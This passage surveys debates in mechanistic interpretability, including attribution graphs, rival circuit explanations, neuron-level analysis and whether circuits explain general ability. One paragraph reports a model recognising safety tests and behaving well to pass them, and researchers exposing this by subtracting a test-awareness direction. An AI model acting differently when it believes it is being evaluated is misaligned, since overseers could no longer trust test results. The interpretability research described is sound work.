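For large models, the main evidence comes from attribution graphs, which include a measure of what they leave out. Suppose a feed-forward layer adds 10 units in some direction and the transcoder that replaces it produces only 8. The graph includes the missing 2 as an error point, so that its total matches the model exactly on that prompt. Nobody knows what produced the missing 2, so arrows run from the error point to later features but none run into it, and a path traced backward ends there.

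Error points also limit the predictions researchers can make from a graph. To predict the effect of changing a feature, they hold the errors fixed, but in the real model the errors may change too. *Circuit Tracing* reports that replacing the feed-forward layers of an 18-layer test model with transcoders, without adding the errors back, left the most likely next token unchanged only about half the time.

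Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is harder to interpret than a recovery score because it depends on the researchers' judgement of what is satisfying, and because they had reasons for choosing the prompts rather than sampling at random from what people ask Claude. An ability such as fixing a bug also takes many tokens. If the graphs succeeded independently on a quarter of tokens, they would explain all of a ten-token repair about once in a million attempts. The successes are surely not independent, so the real figure would be higher, but nobody has measured it.

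Defenders can point out that every explanation is partial, and a partial explanation can be adequate when the missing part makes no difference to the ability, or when researchers know where the gap is and roughly how much it matters. Biologists, for example, explain how DNA replicates without quantum physics, and nobody complains that their account is incomplete. The graphs' error points meet the second condition better than explanations in most sciences do. But this defence doesn't cover the three quarters of prompts without a satisfying graph. Biologists have good reason to think that quantum physics would not overturn their account of replication, but nobody has a comparable reason to think that the model handles the unexplained prompts in the same way as the explained ones. It may be doing something more complicated.

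### Rival explanations of one network

A complete explanation could still have an equally good alternative. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such alternatives in networks small enough to check every candidate. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed "exclusive or", so it answered 1 only if exactly one of its two inputs was 1. A program could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. It could also check whether the first input is 1 without the second, or the second without the first. Both methods always give the same answers, but their intermediate results differ.

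Méloux and colleagues tried the two strategies that interpretability researchers normally use. In the first, they listed every part of the network that could do the task alone, then looked for logical operations that matched the activity of each part's units. Many different parts did the task perfectly, and a single part often had several valid interpretations. In the second, they started with two candidate algorithms and searched for units where swapping states had exactly the effects each algorithm predicted. Both algorithms scored perfectly, each in several different places in the network.

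Error bars cannot help choose between the rival explanations, because all of them score 100% on every possible input. Larger tasks could rule out more of them, since two binary inputs give only four cases in which an explanation can fail. But larger networks also contain many more candidates. GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads alone form about 2 × 10⁴³ different subsets, and researchers can test only a tiny fraction of them.

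Several true descriptions can coexist at different levels, as they do for Marr's cash register, but the usual appeal to levels doesn't reconcile the rival explanations in Méloux and colleagues' study. They anticipated it by fixing the behaviour to be explained and the kind of simplification allowed, so the explanations are at the same level and differ on which steps the network performs or where it performs them.

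Méloux and colleagues consider it reasonable to take a pragmatic view and accept any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it, rather than look for a single one. This leaves open which predictions to test. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. Likewise, two explanations that predict the same results for every experiment so far may predict different results for the next one, which would show that one of them is wrong. If no possible experiment could distinguish them, it isn't clear that they differ in any way that matters.

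A stricter standard would require an explanation to account for all of the network's internal activity, not just a part that is enough for the task. The explanation of the modular-addition network comes close, because it covers most of the hidden units and fits the activations at several stages. This rules out many more rival explanations than matching the output alone would.

### The clock and the pizza

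But that account doesn't apply to every network that learns modular addition. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found a second algorithm. Both algorithms place numbers around a circle, as on a clock face. To add 5 and 9 modulo 12, the "clock" algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found adds the two angles and gets 2. The "pizza" algorithm finds the point halfway between 5 and 9, which lies in the direction of 7. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 2 lie on the straight line through 1 and 7, so the network can read the answer from the line. The name comes from the way such lines divide the circle into slices.

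The clock algorithm works equally well for all pairs of numbers, but the pizza algorithm gives a weaker signal for pairs that are nearly opposite each other on the circle. For example, 4 and 10 also add up to 2, but they are exactly opposite, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which lies on the line for every sum. A network that uses the pizza algorithm therefore has to rely on circles with other frequencies for such pairs. Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell which algorithm a network had learned. Changing how much a network relied on attention could switch it from one algorithm to the other, and some networks used both.

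This result supports a different conclusion from Méloux and colleagues' result, though people sometimes cite the two together. It concerns different networks that behave the same way, and an experiment can tell them apart. This makes it harder to infer a mechanism from behaviour, or to explain every model by studying one, but it doesn't suggest that a particular network lacks a definite mechanism.

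The appeal to levels works much better here. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that the clock and pizza algorithms are both versions of a more abstract procedure, which combines several imprecise remainders to identify one answer. If so, the abstract account explains why all of these networks can add, and the detailed accounts explain why some of them are less accurate when adding 4 and 10.

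### Tests that a random network can pass

To test whether a network follows an algorithm, researchers need a mapping from the network's activations to the algorithm's steps. They usually require this mapping to be linear, so that each step corresponds to a few directions. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Denis Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that without this restriction, and under fairly mild assumptions, a sufficiently flexible mapping can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, they found mappings under which language models with random weights seemed to follow an algorithm for the Mary-and-John task perfectly, even though these models can't do the task at all.

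In such cases, the mapping performs the task. A random network scrambles its input but loses little of the information in it, so a powerful enough mapping can recover the names, work out the answer, and set the activations to whatever values make the network output that answer. Similarly, someone free to choose any codebook, however long, could decode a page of random letters as *Hamlet*.

This is a serious problem for the general definition of a match between a network and an algorithm, but a less serious one for most of the experiments researchers have done. When Feucht and colleagues swapped the starting month in Llama, they changed only a few directions and added nothing complicated. However, they and others still need a reason to think that models store information linearly. A linear test would miss any information stored differently, while a more flexible test might appear to find information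 that the model doesn't contain.

Features have a similar problem. Researchers often judge a sparse autoencoder by whether another language model can describe each feature and then use the description to predict when the feature is active. Joshi and colleagues note that these scores can be high even for random structure. In one test, researchers trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, and the usual overall scores often failed to distinguish these autoencoders from ones trained on real models. This can happen because a random transformer still gives every "dog" a similar vector, so a feature can respond reliably to "dog" even though the network has learned nothing about dogs.

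Researchers can deal with both problems by also running every test on a random network and counting only the difference. Some features of trained models clearly reflect something the model learned. The rhyming and arithmetic experiments are also less vulnerable to these problems than the scores, because they changed what a trained model wrote in specific, predicted ways. Compared with these experiments, an accurate label for a feature is much weaker evidence that the feature helps explain an ability.

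### The return to single neurons

In late 2026, several researchers argued that the field had been looking for the wrong parts. Interpretability researchers had turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons, the hidden units of the feed-forward layers, seemed to respond to unrelated things. A well-known neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects V-shapes (*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, October 2026). According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes lower its activation.

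Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, and that another 7% or so have two related jobs. Cammarata warns that the figures depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one thing. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI had found only 1.7% of neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable, but thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, notes that the two percentages measure different things. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a closer comparison, in which Cammarata re-examined 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL and found one main meaning in about 70% of them.

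Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, did related work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. A neuron with activation a adds

a · w

where w is a vector that stays the same for every text. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is active for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These have almost nothing in common, but both times the neuron makes "John" more likely. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a share of cases, not of neurons, so it doesn't directly confirm Cammarata's 90%. It does suggest that much of the apparent confusion came from looking only at neurons' inputs.

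Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested Goodfire's claims on a Qwen model that sends each token to a few specialised groups of neurons, known as experts. When they switched off all but the most active 7.8% of the experts' neurons at each step, next-token error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Using these descriptions, a judge model distinguished passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because random text seldom contains what a given neuron responds to. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.

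However, many neurons remain. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At one second per neuron, a person would need more than three days to examine the neurons that the largest model needs for a single token.

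### What neurons change

Neurons have one clear advantage over features from a sparse autoencoder, which is that they are parts of the model itself. Researchers don't have to train a second network to find them, and there is no reconstruction error to explain. Neurons also don't change with the autoencoder's settings, as its features do. The network applies its non-linear function to each neuron separately, which gives researchers a further reason to treat neurons as distinct units. Using neurons therefore removes disagreement about how to divide the feed-forward layers into parts, which is one source of rival explanations.

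Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely using neurons as using features from sparse autoencoders, and they used neurons to trace circuits. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in the companion post *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that steering models with neurons works about as well as trained methods, but that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

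*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reached the opposite conclusion about AlexNet, an image model from 2012. It found that directions combining many neurons gave more complete and more understandable explanations than single neurons did. The results may be compatible, because Cammarata reports that changes in network design since then have made neurons much easier to interpret. Cammarata also rejects superposition as the explanation for confusing neurons, but models may still use it elsewhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream, where there is much more need to save space.

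Dividing a network into better parts doesn't guarantee a unique explanation of what those parts do together. Méloux and colleagues found their rival explanations in networks whose units they could examine one by one. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argues that Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose and that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture of any neuron. A neuron that responds to pointed objects might do something quite different in combination with another neuron.

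The looseness matters because a clever enough person can find a common theme in almost any collection of examples. In *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) argue that what look like a model's own concepts are often abstractions supplied by the person explaining it. That may be true of many labels, but we can check. "V-shape" is a better description than "cats and cars" because it correctly implies that the neuron will respond to a V-shaped flame. Whoever thought of a label, we learn something about the network from it if it predicts new cases and the effects of interventions.

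### A contest between explanations

An experiment run like a forecasting tournament, rather than a case study, could decide how far the mechanists' claim holds for large models. Several teams would study the same ability in the same current model, such as repairing faulty loops in code, using randomly drawn prompts so that nobody could pick promising ones. Each team would submit its explanation of how the model does this before seeing the others'. It would then predict what happens when outsiders choose parts of the model and alter them, and which new programs the model will fail to repair.

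The organisers would need to run the same methods on a network with random weights, to see how much of each account comes from the method. They would also need forecasts of the failures from people who had studied only the model's outputs, as McCoy and colleagues did with ciphers. If the teams' accounts agreed with one another and beat both comparisons, the mechanists would have explained that ability by their own standards. If incompatible accounts kept forecasting equally well whichever interventions the outsiders chose, researchers would have useful models of the network but no grounds for calling any of them its algorithm. If people who had studied only the outputs predicted the failures just as well, the circuits would have added little to our understanding of when the model can repair a loop, even if they were accurate.

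## Whether known parts add up to an account of general ability

Suppose such contests went well, and researchers agreed on an accurate account of every circuit in a large language model. They could then explain how the model rhymes, adds and fixes a faulty loop in a program. They might still be unable to explain why one network can do all of these things, or to predict whether it could do something nobody had asked of it before.

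### Donkey Kong transistors

Engineers already understand some complicated machines completely, so researchers can test whether studying the parts of such a machine would lead to the same understanding. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried this with the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I computer and an early Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it, record every wire and alter any part. They studied the simulated chip as neuroscientists study a brain, treating three video games it ran as its behaviour.

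"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment on a simulated chip that ran three video games. The researchers forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each game still started. For 1,565 transistors this made no difference, for 1,560 it stopped all three games, and for 186 it stopped only one. Transistors carry out simple functions, such as addition, that are not specific to any game, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the ones that stopped only Donkey Kong are "Donkey Kong transistors".

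Other methods were also misleading or unhelpful. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but none of the transistors examined had a direct role in setting it. A statistical method that summarises all the activity in a few patterns picked out the chip's clock and its signal for reading and writing memory. Both are real parts of how the chip runs, but finding them does not explain how it processes information.

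Engineering students learn a much better account. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and moves or combines numbers accordingly. The unit that adds numbers consists of one-bit adders, which consist of logic gates, which consist of transistors. This account also explains why the chip can run Donkey Kong or a game nobody has written yet. The chip carries out a small set of instructions in whatever order a program specifies. No list of the transistors that matter for each game would explain this.

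Interpretability researchers use similar methods when they switch off attention heads or look for whatever activates a feature, so a "rhyming head" could be no more specific to rhyming than the "Donkey Kong transistor" was to Donkey Kong. In their best experiments, they go further and correctly predict how swapping an internal state will change the output. Jonas and Kording write that they could have learned more from switching off transistors if they had controlled exactly which code the chip was running, and that they could have searched for an adder if they had known the chip contained them. Researchers had both advantages with the modular-addition network, but they have neither with general ability. The study is evidence that many findings about parts do not automatically add up to a mechanistic explanation, but it is not evidence against such explanations, because the students' account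 of the chip is itself mechanistic.

### Explaining the recipe

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Researchers understand this code well, but they can't say how the network tells a cat from a dog once training has set its millions of weights. Lillicrap and Kording therefore propose explaining a network by its objective, architecture and learning rule.

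They doubt that anyone can describe the trained network briefly. Three rules are enough to avoid losing at tic-tac-toe, although there are 255,168 possible games. Nobody has found such a short list for Go, and however many rules a player knows, the remaining ones still matter. Much of what people know about the world is more like Go. Adults know that balloons can be rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them, and that a famous song mentions red ones. No general principle implies these facts, so a network that knows as much as a person has to store a huge number of such facts.

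This is a good argument about facts, but procedures can be described much more briefly. The induction head and the modular-addition circuit each handle a huge number of cases in a few steps. Similarly, someone could explain how a model retrieves facts without listing the facts. Lillicrap and Kording allow that someone may find a useful description of trained networks. Their proposed test is whether people could use it to write a capable network directly, without training one. The account of modular addition comes close to meeting this standard, but no account of a large language model does.

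The recipe is also longer than it looks because it includes the dataset. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) notes that the dataset is the only part that is clearly not compact. A language model's dataset contains trillions of tokens of text. Unless learning mechanics can show which procedures training will produce, the recipe explains where a model's abilities come from and how to make another model like it, but not how the model does anything in particular.

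### A billion to one

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that language models are complex systems, with huge numbers of weakly interacting parts, and that scientists rarely explain such systems from the bottom up. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking every molecule of air. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind might take up a kilobyte, or about a paragraph, so the explanation would have to be roughly a billion times shorter than the model. If that were possible, they write, it might mean the model could be far smaller too.

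That doesn't follow, because an explanation doesn't have to be able to do what the model does. The students' summary of the 6502 is far shorter than the chip's wiring diagram and can't run Pitfall, but it still explains how the chip works.

Hendrycks and Hiscott are more persuasive about unusual cases. A model may need much of its size to handle situations that no simple rule covers. A short explanation leaves out these situations, which are often the risky ones. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a 2023 study of Chinchilla, in which DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components behind one task. When the researchers changed the task's format slightly, those components accounted for less of the model's performance.

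Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend starting instead with patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering. They note that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that the organisation of the parts matters more than any single part. But an explanation that uses larger patterns can still be an explanation by parts. Meteorologists, for example, ignore molecules and explain storms by fronts and differences in pressure, which are larger parts of the same system. Mechanists accept that a mechanism can be at any level, so much of this dispute is about where to start.

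### An engine and its parts list

In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Kelly (2026) argues that a complete catalogue of circuits would not be a theory of a language model, just as a complete parts list is not a theory of an engine. Circuit studies explain particular behaviours, but not how the circuits combine. Kelly thinks this gap matters most for explaining failures. When a model solves a problem but fails a reworded version, the cause may be an interaction among many components, which a study of any one circuit would miss.

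Kelly wants a "middle-level theory" that connects the training objective, the model's internal organisation and its behaviour. It would have to explain:

- why learning to predict text produces such rich internal representations;
- how local mechanisms combine into the behaviour of the whole model, and when they fail to;
- under what conditions a representation affects the output;
- why some structures appear suddenly during training.

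Kelly proposes that language models perform "representational compression", meaning that they compress the distinctions and relationships that text expresses as well as the text itself. Kelly supports this with a law from W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of the study of self-regulating systems, which states that a system can cope with variety only if it has at least as much variety inside. For example, a machine that must respond differently to each of 100 situations needs at least 100 internal states. Human language is extremely varied, so a good predictor of it must also have great internal variety.

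Kelly accepts that Ashby's law sets only a minimum amount of internal variety and doesn't determine its form. Block's imaginary machine, which looks up a stored reply to everything, has plenty of internal variety but no general procedures. Like the ranking description, "representational compression" fits models with very different abilities. Kelly also acknowledges that the proposal only begins to explain how mechanisms combine and doesn't yet adequately explain sudden changes during training.

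Lillicrap and Kording had already questioned whether a compact middle level exists for brains. Physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure because its atoms are interchangeable and keep little trace of their past, but each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. The same worry applies to a network's weights. However, their argument is about a compact model that could perform the brain's tasks, whereas Kelly's theory would only have to explain how a network performs its tasks. Kelly mostly describes the theory we need rather than supplying it, but anyone who wants to explain general ability will have to show how the mechanisms combine.

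### Shared parts

Mechanists can answer that they never meant to stop at identifying parts. The standard definition of a mechanism includes how its parts are organised, so a description that left out how circuits interact would be incomplete by their own standards. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, agree with the critics that explaining AI systems piece by piece has not shown how they work as a whole. But they think researchers can uncover how the parts are organised with the coordinated strategies life scientists use to discover mechanisms.

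Some evidence suggests that explaining general ability is a smaller task than it looks, because models reuse their parts. Queloz and Beckmann note a finding from the work on how Llama-3.1-8B adds months, that the same 28 neurons in one layer do the adding for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. Models of very different sizes also represent numbers on several circles at once, as the modular-addition network does.

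A short catalogue of mechanisms could explain many abilities if the model reuses the same mechanisms across tasks. If a model had 50 mechanisms, and each task used three different ones in a particular order, the 50 would be enough for 117,600 tasks. Anyone who understood the mechanisms and how the model selects them could explain far more abilities than they could study one by one.

On this view, "general ability" is a name for many abilities with shared parts, and there is no extra ability to explain. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle imagined a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries and offices and then asks where the university is. Someone who knew every circuit and asked where the general ability was might be making the same mistake. But the university is the way its parts work together, which the visitor wouldn't learn from touring the buildings.

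The evidence is also narrow, since addition is a single operation. Nobody has shown that a catalogue of 50 mechanisms, or even 50,000, would account for most of what a model can do. A good test would be to use such a catalogue to predict whether a model can do a task that was not used to compile the catalogue. A catalogue that only covered familiar tasks would not explain how a model proves a new theorem.

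### Coalitions of mechanisms

Queloz and Beckmann describe language models as polyphonic, meaning that mechanisms of varying reliability produce each output together and may support, compete with or replace one another. They compare a model to a jury whose members change every day, where the days correspond to layers and the jurors' notes to features in the residual stream. Each day's jurors read the existing notes, add their own and leave. Some are experts, and others judge witnesses by their manner. Nobody is in charge, but the jury must give a single verdict on the last day.

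Some tasks need more than one mechanism. To add 36 and 59, for example, Haiku needs both the approximate sum and the last digit. For other tasks, any one of several circuits is enough. The 2026 study *All Circuits Lead to Rome* searched GPT-2 for a small set of connections that could perform a task alone, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing connections. In twenty searches, it found multiple circuits with little overlap. A researcher who knew only one of these circuits, and saw that it was inactive on a new problem, might conclude that the model had no sound method for that problem. Queloz and Beckmann call this inference the localisation fallacy, since another circuit may be solving the problem.

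Mechanisms can also interfere with each other. Suppose a reliable mechanism adds 2 to the logit of the correct closing bracket, while three unreliable ones each add 1 to the logit of the same wrong bracket. If nothing else affects the two logits, the model favors the wrong bracket by 3 to 2, even though it contains a mechanism that is always right. Doubling the reliable mechanism's contribution would reverse the result. Queloz and Beckmann cite a study of real models in which strengthening the reliable mechanisms for balancing brackets could raise accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%.

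A model can have one ability without another that usually accompanies it in people. GPT-4o correctly explained that the first and third lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme. But when it had to complete such a poem, it paired "out" with "soft", and when asked, it correctly said that those words don't rhyme. A person who made that mistake would probably have misunderstood the scheme, but GPT-4o may have used different mechanisms to explain the scheme, apply it and check the rhyme.

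Polyphony supports Kelly's side of the argument more than the cataloguers', because a researcher could know every mechanism in the bracket example and still predict the wrong output if they didn't know how strongly each one contributes. But researchers found the competing mechanisms, and changed which ones prevailed, by working inside the model, so polyphony doesn't show that studying a model from the bottom up is hopeless.

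Claims about ability are harder to refute if someone can always explain a model's failure by suggesting that it has a sound mechanism that was inactive or outweighed. Queloz and Beckmann reduce this problem by asking separately whether a sound mechanism is present, whether the model activates and applies it correctly, and whether the mechanism controls the output. Researchers can test each of these by experiment, as they did with the brackets.

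Venhoff and colleagues (2026), whose work Queloz and Beckmann describe, found that a reasoning model's chain of thought breaks down into a small set of moves, such as planning, checking and backtracking. The base model already had activation patterns for these moves. The researchers trained a simple classifier to choose the next move and nudge the base model's activations towards it, which closed most of the performance gap between the two models. A model may therefore be a good general reasoner partly because it chooses well among moves it can already make. Researchers can study that choice as a mechanism. It isn't clear how far this finding applies to the much longer reasoning behind the proofs of 2026.

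### Pragmatists and optimists

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, and that it would measure progress with practical test tasks. The team didn't rule out reaching more ambitious goals with more time, but wrote that near-complete reverse-engineering still seemed "far out of reach".

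Its main example is Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Researchers found a direction in its activations for awareness of being tested and subtracted it, and the rate rose to about 8%. They didn't need to know how the model recognises a test. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) adds that this simple technique worked better than more complex ones.

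The team also regretted how it had studied sparse autoencoders in 2024. It had measured how accurately they rebuilt a model's activations from a few features, but couldn't say what a smaller error meant for understanding the model. It learned more by testing the practical prediction that classifiers built on these features would handle unfamiliar data better, and found that they generally didn't.

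One reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that curiosity drives the most important discoveries, and that Newton and Darwin could not have planned theirs around expected benefits. Another replied that most progress comes from small steps. Both can be right, because a field can pursue practical results and a theory at once, though the results would not provide the theory.

Other researchers still hope for full understanding. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* says that in 2024 and 2025 the field gave up on finding one true technique, but that it has since become exciting again. Much of the renewed optimism comes from Cammarata's claim that most neurons have one main job. According to thezvi, an OpenAI employee thought the claim might be remembered as a major moment in scientific history, while many interpretability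 researchers were much less impressed. thezvi considers it important but doesn't think interpretability is about to be solved. Anthropic's team has also continued to look for better parts, and its *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes work on a new type of sparse autoencoder.

If Cammarata is right, researchers will have a much better list of what each neuron does. They could then trace circuits more easily, which might show how the circuits combine. But knowing each neuron's function isn't enough to predict which of several competing circuits will determine the next token.

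### Enough for what?

Some of these disagreements arise because people want explanations for different purposes. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) observes that neuroscientists seldom state exactly what kind of understanding they want, though they need to know this to choose good methods. The biologist Yuri Lazebnik proposed in 2002 that people understand a system when they can fix a broken one. By that standard, researchers understood one of Gemma 2 2B's bugs, because suppressing the features for a minus sign made the model write the correct formula. They still had not explained how Gemma chooses formulas in general.

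Pafla and colleagues describe a clinic that has to decide which patients with chest pain should see a heart specialist the same day. Staff add 1 point for an abnormal heart trace, 1 for a raised level of troponin (a protein that damaged heart muscle releases) and half a point for being over 65. They subtract 1 if the pain clearly has another cause. Patients with at least 2 points go straight to the specialist. A patient over 65 with an abnormal trace has 1.5 points, and a raised troponin result takes the total to 2.5.

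The score gives the staff an excellent explanation of the decision, because they can check it, dispute it and work out what would have changed the decision. When the clinic tries a chatbot instead, the chatbot gives plausible reasons but no definite answer about what changing a single result would do. The score is sufficient for running the clinic, but it doesn't help a student who wants to know why damaged heart muscle releases troponin, because it isn't a theory of heart disease.

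The purpose of an explanation determines which question it has to answer, but some answers are still better than others. Whether a raised troponin result changes the decision depends on the rule, and whether suppressing a feature fixes a bug depends on the model. An account of one mechanism can therefore fully succeed for an engineer who has one bug to fix, even if it contributes little to a theory of general ability.

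A list of a model's circuits would not be much help in deciding whether to give the model a job that nobody has tried it on, unless the list came with an account of how the model selects and combines those circuits. Similarly, a list of the transistors in the 6502 microprocessor would not be much help in working out which games the chip could play. In both cases, running the system would be an easier way to find out.
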